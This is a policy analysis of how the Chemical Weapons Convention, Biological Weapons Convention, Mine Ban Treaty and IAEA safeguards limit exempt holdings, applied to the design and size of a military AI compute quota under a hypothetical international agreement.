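From 2014 the Secretariat's Declaration Assessment Team compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews. It raised 26 "outstanding issues" with the Syrian government where these did not match, and resolved seven. Under this pressure Syria amended its declaration 20 times and admitted to another production facility, four research and development sites and work on six more agents. In 2018 inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah, near Damascus, and six years later Syria still had not explained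 it.

So the team could show that the declaration was false, but it could not find what was missing while the government that had hidden it remained in power. Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, now with the new government's help, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), which covers the weeks to 23 May, also reports that:

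- more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared ones may have had a part in the programme, and inspectors had visited more than 20 of them;
- barrels buried in the ground contained two chemical warfare agents;
- 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating;
- the declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete.

Some of the bombs match the type used in attacks in March and April 2017, and the rockets match those fired at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the new government had made the discovery possible by providing access and documents (UN News' *Syria*). Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

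Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs in August. If the bombs were full, 24 kg of agent in each would have been enough to exceed Syria's one-tonne limit. By October the other members had restored to Syria the rights they suspended in 2021.

The long effort in Syria kept the OPCW from ever accepting the country's declaration and gave inspectors a list of places to go once they could. But the weapons stayed hidden for more than 12 years, even though the OPCW watched Syria more closely than any other country.

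### The inspection that nobody has requested

Negotiators foresaw that a state might hide a programme, and they gave every member the right to demand a challenge inspection. Unlike a routine inspection, it can go to any place in another member state, declared or not, and the state has no right to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part X* reserves the task for specially designated inspectors. It works like this:

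1. The requesting state names the place and sets out its concern and the evidence behind it.
2. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope.
3. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing.
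4. The two sides negotiate how much the inspectors may see. The host has up to 108 hours from the landing to let them in, and meanwhile they can watch the exits and check departing vehicles.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours. The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, but it must try to resolve the concern by other means.

These rules would cover a test range with too much agent, so a challenge inspection could also close the gap in the holding limit. By the end of 2024, no state had requested one. States don't have to explain why they haven't, so the reasons are partly guesswork.

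The threat of inspection may be enough to stop many members from cheating, because their governments know that inspectors could arrive anywhere within days. But deterrence can't fully explain the lack of inspection requests, because 45 states were suspicious enough of Russia to question it formally and none of them asked for an inspection.

Another reason no state has requested a challenge inspection is that the accuser has more to lose than the accused. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have proved its innocence and demand to see one of the accuser's defence laboratories. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. The Office of Justice Programs' *Conduct Challenge Inspections Under Chemical Weapons Convention* summarises a 2002 workshop where 28 experts from eight countries tried to identify the political and logistical problems in advance. The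 longer challenge inspections go unused, the more a first request would look like a grave escalation, which makes states more reluctant to make one.

Governments may also doubt that a challenge inspection would work. With 12 hours' notice and up to 108 hours of negotiation, a host could have five days to prepare. It would struggle to clear a factory of all traces in that time, but it could easily move the few grams of agent needed for an assassination. The request must also name a site, and a government may know who used a poison without knowing where it was made.

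States have often had easier options than a challenge inspection. Britain and Germany could invite the OPCW to collect samples on their own territory without Russia's consent. In Syria, a Security Council resolution and special decisions of the Executive Council gave inspectors wider powers than a single challenge inspection would have.

The last two explanations fit the known cases best. In the Salisbury and Navalny cases, the physical evidence was in Britain and Germany, and inspectors would have had no obvious site to visit in Russia. The explanations fit Syria less well, because the Secretariat had specific doubts about it for years. The existing missions there probably made a challenge inspection seem unnecessary, although Assad's government obstructed them by refusing access to the OPCW team that was identifying the attackers. Fear of retaliation is harder to test, because governments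 that held back for that reason would be unlikely to admit it.

### How well the design holds up

The Convention's drafters could reasonably answer that the ceiling was meant to limit declared work, not to catch secret programmes. The ban covers everything else, in any amount. A government that makes sarin in a hidden factory will leave it out of its national total, however carefully inspectors check that total. Counting every gram in universities and hospitals would be expensive and would mostly reveal honest mistakes.

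The rules on sites also make a hidden programme easier to condemn. If an intelligence agency learned that an army laboratory outside the declared system had made 5 kg of VX, the laboratory would be illegal whatever the work was for, because a state may make agent for protective purposes only at its declared sites. If the Convention limited only purposes, the government could say that the work was for testing masks, and its critics would have to prove otherwise. An agreement on AI could gain the same advantage by requiring states to declare every site with exempt chips. A secret military cluster would then be a breach, and nobody would have to show what it was computing.

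This defence is legally sound, but it depends on somebody finding the laboratory. The Convention assigns that job to national intelligence and challenge inspections, and in practice only intelligence has done any of it. Intelligence can establish that a state is cheating without establishing where, as in Syria, and a government with powerful allies or a veto can withstand the accusation for years. The rule also doesn't cover poisons outside the schedules. A state can lawfully make those without declaring a Schedule 1 site, so its accusers must again prove what they are for.

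How much undeclared chemical weapons matter depends on the quantity. The amounts used in Salisbury and against Navalny were far too small for a national ceiling to affect, and no inspection system could reliably find them. Syria is the more serious case, because it hid enough munitions for further attacks. But the hidden stock was much smaller than the roughly 1,300 tonnes it gave up, and Syria could not rebuild an arsenal of that size while inspectors visited its known sites and other states watched its imports.

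The defence does not justify the weakness in the holding limit. When a military test range receives agent from an SSSF, the state has already named it as the recipient. The OPCW would need only a yearly report of what the range used and had left, plus an occasional visit to weigh the stock. Commercial secrecy, which explains the exemption for small laboratories, is hardly a concern at a military range. The drafters controlled production closely but left storage elsewhere to national governments, so a state with an SSSF could exceed the holding limit without hiding a factory or filing a false account.

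## How other treaties limit what they exempt

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must be able to justify any Schedule 1 chemicals it holds, even if the total is well below a tonne. Other agreements on dangerous weapons and materials limit their exemptions differently. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Mine Ban Treaty limit exempt holdings to what a state can justify and set no number. Nuclear safeguards agreements let inspectors check that states are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. They set a small fixed limit for one exemption and no limit for another, which covers submarine fuel.

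### Biological agents

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from making or keeping microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty has no list of agents and no numerical limits, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine without a fixed cap on the amount.

A ceiling would mean little for microbes because they multiply. A laboratory with a fermenter can grow kilograms from a single vial within days, so the amount in its freezer shows little about what it could have a week later. Toxins don't multiply, and two of them, ricin and saxitoxin, are also Schedule 1 chemicals. A state with 200 kg of ricin would be under the one-tonne limit but would struggle to justify the amount under either the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention.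 The site that made the ricin would have to declare it to the OPCW, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to receive a declaration.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly reports on their biological defence programmes, but nobody verifies them. According to Wasil and colleagues, members deal with suspected violations through consultation. They can also complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, which ran the largest secret biological weapons programme, had a veto there.

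The Soviet programme far exceeded anything vaccine research could need, so the rule's wording was adequate for that case. It works less well for small quantities. In December 2001 the US Army acknowledged that it had made small amounts of powdered anthrax in Utah to test defensive equipment. The Army considered this lawful, and other governments had no numerical limit against which to judge that claim.

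### Landmines kept for training

Article 3 of the Mine Ban Treaty lets members keep some antipersonnel mines to develop and teach ways of finding, clearing and destroying them. They may keep no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary", and they must report their holdings every year.

ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions, counts 62 members that keep mines. They hold 110,162 in total, of which 24 members hold 96,709. The official count is 58, according to the Twenty-Second Meeting of the States Parties' *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). The two lists differ on eight countries. One is Cambodia, which has told the other members that its retained mines no longer meet the treaty's definition of a mine.

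The states that keep mines have very different ideas of the minimum. Burundi keeps four, Germany 81 and Finland 15,509, while about 100 members keep none. Few of the largest holders use many of their mines, as ICBL-CMC's figures show:

| State | First declared | Latest total (for 2024) | Used in 2024 | Years the stock would last at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 16,500 | 15,509 | 82 | 189 |
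| Bangladesh | 15,000 | 12,050 | 0 | No use |
| Sri Lanka | 21,153 | 6,121 | 2,304 | 3 |
| Sweden | 13,948 | 5,041 | 120 | 42 |
| France | 4,539 | 1,774 | 7 | 253 |

Bangladesh last reported using any of its retained mines in 2013. Campaigners complain that many members keep the same number of mines year after year, and argue that keeping them for long periods without using them could amount to stockpiling, which the treaty bans. This is a reasonable reading of the treaty's "absolutely necessary" limit, but the treaty doesn't appoint anyone to rule on it.

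The Mine Ban Treaty also has no routine inspections to check how many mines a country keeps. Sri Lanka reported 7,339 mines for 2023 and used 2,304 in 2024, which should have left 5,035, but it reported 6,121. ICBL-CMC suggests that it may have acquired more without reporting them. An OPCW inspector who found such a gap at a declared chemical site would ask to see the site's records.

Only 79 of the 163 members that owed a yearly report in 2025 had filed one (48%), according to the official count. The totals for Djibouti, Kenya and Tanzania date from 2004 to 2008. The members' current action plan asks each state to review its holdings annually and destroy any excess. The treaty's president is to contact any state that provides no information for two years in a row.

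Finland's withdrawal from the treaty was due to take effect on 10 January 2026, and its government has said it intends to lay mines along the Russian border. Withdrawal would free Finland to use its 15,509 training mines, the largest such stock in the treaty, in war. That is a small number militarily, since Poland, which also gave notice to leave, has considered laying as many as a million mines. The stock therefore matters less than Finland's plan to start producing mines again.

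### One exempt kilogram of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that non-nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each of these states has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the model INFCIRC/153, that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Under paragraph 37 of the model, the state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts.

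At no time may a state have more than one kilogram of exempt plutonium and enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The kilogram is a weighted total:

- plutonium counts at its full weight;
- uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight × its enrichment;
- uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as its weight × 5 × its enrichment squared.

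| Material | What 1 kg counts as | Most a state can exempt if it exempts nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 93% (weapons grade) | 0.93 kg | 1.08 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 0.20 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% (typical power-station fuel) | 0.008 kg | 125 kg |

The two uranium formulas give the same result at 20% enrichment, so a state gains nothing by keeping its uranium just below that level. Separate limits apply to less dangerous materials, such as 10 tonnes for natural uranium and 20 tonnes for thorium.

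The chemical negotiators did not use this kind of weighting. It is easier for uranium because the danger depends largely on enrichment, which inspectors can measure. The one-kilogram limit is also easy to compare with the amount needed for a bomb. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which a state might make one, so the exemption for plutonium is an eighth of the IAEA's plutonium figure.

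The IAEA can also track the national total itself, because it starts from an inventory of all the state's declared peaceful material and the state must request every exemption. The OPCW has no such inventory to start from for the holding limit.

### Submarine fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids these states to build nuclear weapons, but it doesn't forbid all military uses of nuclear energy. A navy may run submarines on reactors, and it doesn't want inspectors on board. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use, in the following way:

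1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it will not use the material in weapons and that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes.
2. The two sides make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
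4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but it has no say over the military activity and no right to classified knowledge of it. Paragraph 14 sets no upper limit on the amount of material exempted. Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026) that the naval programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea will exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its safeguards. He expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade. One tonne of uranium enriched to 93% contains 930 kg of uranium-235, about 37 times the IAEA's 25 kg benchmark.

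The danger in Australia's case is smaller than the quantity alone suggests. Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire the submarines under AUKUS, a 2021 pact. Australia is to receive the fuel inside sealed reactor units, and removing the uranium would be difficult and hard to hide. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. But the three governments chose these protections, and paragraph 14 does not require other states to adopt them.

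No country had concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. The talks stood as follows:

- **Australia.** The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026) told the IAEA's Board of Governors in June that talks were continuing. They covered the approach for the new naval facilities and the structure of the material balance area, the zone for which the IAEA compares what comes in with what goes out. Meanwhile, inspectors had visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples.
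- **Brazil.** It is also still in talks. Its safeguards agreement has four parties, and Brazil is working out "special procedures" for the submarine with the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine nuclear accounting agency, as the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes.
- **South Korea.** It held its first technical consultation with the IAEA on 8 October 2026. It plans to make its fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%.

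Governments also disagree about who should set the rules. China wants the Board and all the IAEA's member states to settle them for South Korea's submarines, while the United States says the agency has the authority to negotiate them (VOA, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*). The UK, speaking for the AUKUS partners, has promised that the finished arrangement for Australia will go to the Board "for appropriate action" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026), which leaves open whether the Board would have to approve it.

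For now, the countries that supply the fuel provide a check that paragraph 14 lacks. Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna told the Board that Britain and the United States may transfer nuclear material to Australia only after the arrangement is in place. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. Brazil enriches its own uranium, so suppliers have less influence over it.

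### The designs compared

| Exemption | Number or justification | Who counts | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | One tonne held, one tonne acquired a year, and justification | The state, with OPCW inspectors at declared sites | Corrected declaration; members can suspend rights or go to the UN |
| Biological agents | Justification | The state | Consultation; complaint to the Security Council |
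| Retained mines | The minimum "absolutely necessary" | The state, in a yearly report | Questions from other members, who can vote to send a fact-finding mission |
| Nuclear material, paragraph 37 | One weighted kilogram, with separate limits in tonnes for less dangerous material | The IAEA, from the state's requests | The Board can report the state to the Security Council |
| Naval fuel, paragraph 14 | No number; any military use that the treaty does not forbid | The state, which reports the total to the IAEA | As for paragraph 37, but no arrangement exists yet |

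The OPCW enforces a ceiling on national stocks without knowing their total size. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the IAEA would know the total but have no ceiling to compare it with. Of these three arrangements, only paragraph 37 of the same agreement gives an outside body both a total and a ceiling, and the amounts it covers are so small that states have little reason to resist.

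Enforcement of all these treaties ultimately depends on how much governments care. But the IAEA's Board can act without proof of cheating if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The IAEA (2026) relied on this principle in January when it told Iran that, without declarations and access, it would not be able to conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. A state that keeps inspectors out therefore loses its clean record with the agency. The Biological Weapons Convention has no process for giving states such a record.

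### What a fixed number adds

A numerical limit lets other states recognise a breach without first agreeing on what the material is for. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. The United States left the deal in 2018, and when Iran's stock passed 300 kg in July 2019, IAEA inspectors confirmed it on the day Iran announced it. No such number applies to Sweden's 5,041 mines, so other members can only ask whether it needs that many.

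A numerical limit also applies before a state has built anything. A state gives notice under paragraph 14 only once it has plans and probably a budget, when other governments are less likely to dissuade it.

A numerical limit needs inspectors to verify compliance. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both governments promised to stay within the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems, but Wasil and colleagues point out that the lack of verification made it harder to confirm that they did.

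### What it costs

A uniform limit has to be high enough for the state with the greatest need. Sri Lanka, which had a long civil war and many minefields to clear, first declared 21,153 retained mines. If the Mine Ban Treaty had set a uniform limit at that level, its 166 members in 2025 could together have kept 3.5 million mines, about 32 times what they actually kept. Separate quotas would bring back the argument over how many mines each state may keep, which an equal limit avoids.

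The other drawback is that states may come to treat a ceiling as an entitlement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Within a few years the main naval powers were all building cruisers at or near both limits, because none wanted a weaker ship than its rivals were allowed. If a finance ministry questioned a large ship, the navy could now reply that the treaty permitted it.

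Nothing similar seems to have happened with Schedule 1 chemicals, but governments gain little from having more sarin for testing masks. Military computing is more like cruisers, because armed forces want more of it for its own sake.

Requiring states to justify what they hold below the ceiling is meant to prevent this, but it works only if someone outside the government can question the justification. Otherwise a state can answer any complaint by saying it is under the limit. The rules for changing the limit also matter. Paragraph 37 lets the IAEA's Board replace its limits with "greater amounts" for all states, but doesn't let the Board lower them. If a quota had the same rule, each state that reached its limit would have a reason to ask for more, and the others would have no easy way to lower the limit again.

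## What a compute quota would count, and how large it could be

The convention limits Schedule 1 chemicals by weight, which is measured the same way in every country and every year, so its negotiators never had to argue about the unit. A compute quota could limit the number of chips, their combined speed, the electricity they draw, or the calculations they perform in a year, and these measures would produce very different quotas.

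The Convention limits both the stock of Schedule 1 chemicals a state holds and the amount it acquires in a year. The table matches each computing unit to the chemical limit it most resembles.

| Unit | What it limits | Nearest chemical limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | Stock | Holding limit | Slow and fast chips count the same |
| Capacity (FLOP/s or H100-equivalents) | Stock, weighted by speed | Holding limit | No limit on years of use |
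| Electrical power (megawatts) | Stock, indirectly | Holding limit | Newer chips do more with each watt |
| Capacity added in a year | Growth | Annual limit, copied literally | No limit on the use of chips already held |
| Computing work in a year (FLOP) | Use | Annual limit, copied for its effect | Needs constant measurement inside secret sites |

### Chips and their speed

A count of chips would be the easiest figure for inspectors to check, but chips differ too much for the count to work alone. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Under a quota of 10,000 chips, a state that bought TPUv7s could therefore have the equivalent of about 23,000 H100s.

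A count also needs a rule for which chips to include. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, includes only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of about 19.4. With this cutoff, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 would use as much of the quota as an H100, which is about four times as powerful. A chip with a TPP of 3,900 would use none of the quota, so a government could install large numbers of chips designed to fall just below the cutoff.

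A limit on total capacity avoids both problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would ban large AI training runs worldwide. It defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16). Scher and colleagues add up the capacity of all the chips in a cluster, because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

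The parties would still have to agree on the number format for measuring chip speed. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If a chip matched the H100 at 16 bits but could not do 8-bit arithmetic, it would count as one H100-equivalent under the draft treaty and about half of one under Epoch AI's method. A state with many such chips would strongly prefer Epoch AI's method, because less of its compute would count against the quota.

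Memory and connection speed also matter, because a chip with too little memory or slow links to its neighbours spends much of its time waiting for data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) considers measures of both but finds them too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger for controls. Scher and colleagues include a simple memory limit in their draft, under which a cluster can stay unmonitored only if it has no more than 16 H100-equivalents and no more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit although they count as only ten H100-equivalents. A military quota could use the same ratio of 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, which would allow 800 terabytes for a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

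For a quota on holdings, capacity in H100-equivalents with a matching memory limit looks like the best of these units. The H100 can still serve as the reference chip even though it is old and, by January 2026, brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### Electricity

Power is an attractive unit for a quota because outsiders can estimate it without entering a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats 10 megawatts as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. But The Decoder reports over 15 million H100-equivalents drawing over 10 gigawatts, or about 15,000 per 10 megawatts. Part of this difference may come from what each estimate includes, since Epoch AI puts the total draw of a data centre at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A power quota would have to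 say whether it covered the chips or the whole building.

The conversion also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity from the power figures the company has disclosed. The last column applies each year's ratio to a 10-megawatt site.

| End of year | OpenAI's power (GW) | Estimated H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 10 MW |
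|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 6,700 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | 8,900 |

The trend is rough because the inputs are rounded, but a 10-megawatt quota would have allowed almost 80% more capacity in 2025 than in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion depends on an assumption about which Nvidia chips OpenAI was using. A defence ministry would probably keep its mix of chips secret. Power is therefore better as a cross-check on a declared figure than as the quota itself.

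### A chip goes on working

Because computing does not use up a chip, a cap on holdings permits unlimited cumulative use.

The amount of work in any one year does have a maximum. A chip can be busy all day and still reach much less than 100% of it, because the chip has to wait for memory and for other chips. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents would do this much work in a year:

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

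Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore allow about six times that much computation every year. As far as public data show, the computation used in the largest training runs has since grown by a factor of four to five each year.

The state could exceed 1.3 × 10^26 by running the chips at their theoretical maximum, which would give 2.5 times as much. Switching to 8-bit numbers would also roughly double the count under the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft. That rule uses the higher of the total operations and their 16-bit equivalent, so that nobody can lower the count by changing the format.

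A cap on capacity works mainly by making large computations slow. A cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed does about 10^22 FLOP in a week and would need about two years to reach 10^24, the level above which the draft would ban training runs. A government with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would reach that level in three days.

Chips also differ from chemical agents in what their use builds up over time. A laboratory that uses a kilogram of sarin every month for ten years has no more sarin at the end than it started with, but a government that trains a model in monthly stages can save the result of each stage and continue from it. The finished model is a file, which the government can copy to other sites and keep using after it has given up the chips that trained it.

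### Would a yearly limit help?

The literal equivalent of the Convention's annual limit would be a cap on the capacity a state acquires in a year. A state with a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents and an annual limit of 2,500 would need four years to fill the quota, and four more to replace all its chips with newer ones. This would slow a build-up and give other governments time to react, but it would not restrict the chips the state already had.

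A cap on FLOP performed would restrict them. It would also let armed forces keep spare capacity for emergencies while limiting what they do in ordinary years. Suppose a state may hold 10,000 H100-equivalents and perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, which is an average utilisation of 19%. In a war, it might run everything as hard as it could. The year's allowance would last about 70 days at the theoretical maximum, or about 170 days at the 40% utilisation in the earlier example. Once it ran out, no government would switch off its intelligence systems to stay within a treaty.

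A yearly limit would therefore be most useful in peacetime, and negotiators would probably need a clause on what happens in war. A yearly limit would also require someone to measure the use of secret computers all year, while a holding limit requires only an occasional count of the chips. If negotiators could get only one, the holding limit would be better, because it at least caps how much a state could compute in a year.

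### Why a fixed quota would grow

A tonne of VX made in 2026 would be no deadlier than a tonne made in 1966, but the value of a compute quota changes over time.

Better hardware would loosen some quotas over time. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a quota set in dollars would buy about 3.7 times as much capacity after five years. Quotas set in chips or megawatts would also allow more capacity as hardware improved. A quota set in FLOP/s would not, which is the strongest reason for using that unit.

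The other is better algorithms, and no choice of hardware unit protects against them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would match 30,000 running today's algorithms after one year, and 270,000 after three. The table compares three ways of handling this and gives the quota's value under each in terms of today's algorithms.

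| Years after signing | Fixed quota: value | Shrinking quota: permitted capacity | Quota reviewed every two years: permitted capacity | Reviewed quota: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 3,333 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 370 | 1,111 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 123 | 123 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 2,430,000 | 41 | 123 | 30,000 |

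The shrinking quota stays worth 10,000 throughout, but by the fifth year it allows the state only 41 H100-equivalents outside inspection. A general staff seems very unlikely to agree to this. The reviewed quota ends up almost as small, and just before each review it is worth nine times what the parties intended.

The threefold rate is a past average and may not hold, because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The rate also describes training, so a navy that uses its chips to run an existing sonar classifier would gain much less from new training methods. An agreement could slow the drift by restricting research on algorithms, as the draft does. But classified laboratories would be the easiest places to hide such research, so the drift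 might slow least for the chips under the quota.

A fixed quota would also shrink as a share of the world's AI capacity. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of the year. If it kept tripling every year, a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 0.05% of the world total to 0.0002% in five years. A government that cared mainly about keeping up with its rivals' civilian industry would therefore see its quota as shrinking, even though a government worried about what a secret programme could build would see it as growing.

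### Who would change the number

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should meet regularly to revise compute thresholds. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. Under their proposal, when a model reached a given score on a test of ability with less computation than the previous best, the panel would lower the threshold to match. For a military quota, the panel would have to rely on civilian models, because secret military models would not be available for testing.

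The draft by Scher and colleagues allows faster changes. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. After 30 days the change would lapse unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could block approval.

With a veto like this, the rule for what happens when the two sides disagree matters more than the review itself. If a quota stays fixed until both agree to lower it, the side that benefits from the drift can keep benefiting by doing nothing. If the quota falls every year unless both agree to keep it, the side that wants to keep its chips has to persuade the other.

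Governments have accepted cuts before. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty led the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and that the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. A falling compute quota would be easier in one respect, because a state could move surplus chips into inspected civilian data centres instead of destroying them. But START was a single reduction to a level that both sides could accept for years, and a quota that fell by two-thirds a year would never reach such a level.

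### How much computing armed forces want

The one-tonne limit works because lawful uses require far less of these chemicals than an army would need to use them as a weapon. Negotiators could have set the limit almost anywhere between those two amounts and still had a workable treaty.

Excluded military compute would have no comparable gap, because the exemption would be broad. Under the Convention, a defence ministry may use sarin for protection but not for attack. A ministry could use exempt chips to plan supplies, read intercepted messages, choose targets or train new models. These are all military uses, and more chips would help with most of them.

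The best public evidence of demand comes from the United States. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published in April, requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The money would replace scattered clusters of chips, which the department calls inefficient and unsustainable, with government-owned infrastructure. This would include a "strategic training core", computing centres alongside the regional commands, and containerised computers for the field. A further $2.4 billion would go to "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified.

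The spending would be spread over several years, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. Other accounts give smaller figures that probably overlap with the $46.0 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and their chips. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers the procurement part, which had no funding in 2025 or 2026.

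None of these documents gives a number of chips, but chip prices allow a rough conversion. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. The table shows how many H100-equivalents the money would buy at that price, depending on how much of it went to chips rather than buildings, power and staff.

| Share spent on chips | From $46.0 billion | From $4.2 billion |
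|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 million | 130,000 |
| Half | 740,000 | 67,000 |
| A tenth | 150,000 | 13,000 |

Even the lowest figure exceeds a quota of 10,000. The middle figure for the full request is more than two-fifths of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Newer chips give more capacity per dollar than the H100, so these conversions are more likely too low than too high.

The request shows only what the department wants. All of the $46.0 billion depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure, and Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, was sceptical of that route, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. The figures also leave out existing clusters. Still, negotiators would argue for what their government wants, and what the department wants is open-ended. Its stated aim is to "build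 enduring strategic advantage", which depends on how much the other side has rather than on a fixed need.

Neither China nor Russia is known to publish a comparable figure. Epoch AI's estimates for China cover chips sold to companies based there but leave out smuggled ones. They don't show how many chips the armed forces use.

### Looking for a gap

Whether a number could fit also depends on how much uninspected computing the other parties could tolerate. Researchers disagree widely about this:

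- Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent superintelligent AI altogether, would monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.
- Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and would leave smaller ones alone.
- Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals for regulation often use a cluster capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s as a trigger for closer scrutiny. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

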